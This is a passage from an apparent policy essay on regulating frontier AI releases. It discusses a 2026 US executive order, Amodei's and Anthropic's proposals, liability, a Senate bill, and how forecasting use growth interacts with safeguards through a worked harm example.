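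The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower still. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability. The order explicitly rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence, and it does not mention a model's safeguards or number of users.

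The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the order sets no minimum wait before release to the public. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The government could use its early access to test a gate, but the order doesn't require developers to wait for the result.

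In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for much stronger rules, similar to those for aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse releases. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, of the same name, would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. It covers hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems and the automation of AI research. Testing only the model would limit only the risk per use.

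Amodei's November proposals would also require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check whether the safeguards worked as described. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They would be well placed to see launch plans and internal forecasts, but under the proposals they would not have to judge whether a safeguard is speeding up a release.

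Another proposal would slow companies directly by making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would be the same however good a company's safeguards were. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and thinks the wait should be longer. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than let them go ahead once their safeguards are good enough. This matters for risk compensation because a better gate makes a safety condition easier to meet but does not loosen a fixed limit.

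Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. Liability is useful here because it grows with total harm. A company that doubles its customers roughly doubles what it might have to pay, without any regulator having to forecast the growth. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and a victim may be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient.

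Congress may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care could cover harm from growth that a company should have foreseen, but requiring the forecast would be clearer.

### Objections

Limits on release keep useful tools from people who would never misuse them. A small laboratory may wait months for a model that a large one already has. Amodei concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to judge these trade-offs well. These are good reasons to limit permissions before limiting who can use a model, and to require a forecast of benefits alongside the forecast of harm. They are a weaker case against forecasting harm, because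 a forecast doesn't keep a model from anyone.

Rivals may ignore rules that one company adopts voluntarily. Amodei responds that responsible companies can lead others to follow. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that a company leading on safety while racing to build stronger AI encourages others to do both. Companies are also least likely to voluntarily copy a rule that would lose them market share, such as a limit on users, so such a limit should apply to every large developer. A company that wants to drop the limit because of something a rival has done should have to show how much the extra release would add to total harm.

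Even a national rule will not bind every foreign developer, and it cannot recall published weights. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Withholding a capability from the public may therefore give defenders only a few extra months to patch software.

The rules have to be stricter for a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, because the developer can't stage or withdraw access once people have copies. The safety case should count only the protection that the gate still provides after fine-tuning. A classifier that runs on the developer's servers wouldn't count, since anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

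The most serious objection to these rules is that they could punish developers for building gates. If a company had to forecast its growth only when it added a safeguard, it might avoid the forecast by adding none or by hiding the ones it had. In the worked example, four times the use would cause 40 units of harm without a gate and 11.2 with one, so a rule that discouraged the gate could do far more harm than the response it was meant to control.

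The forecast should therefore apply to every major release, whether or not it has a gate. The rules can also let the developer keep part of the gain. At constant use, the gate in the example cuts harm from 10 units to 2.8. If a regulator set the limit halfway between them, at 6.4 units, use could grow to about 2.3 times its current level while the public kept half of the safety gain. Without the gate, the developer would have to cut use by more than a third to meet the same limit, so it would still have a strong reason to build the gate. It would also have a reason to reduce the harms the gate doesn't cover, since that would let use grow further.
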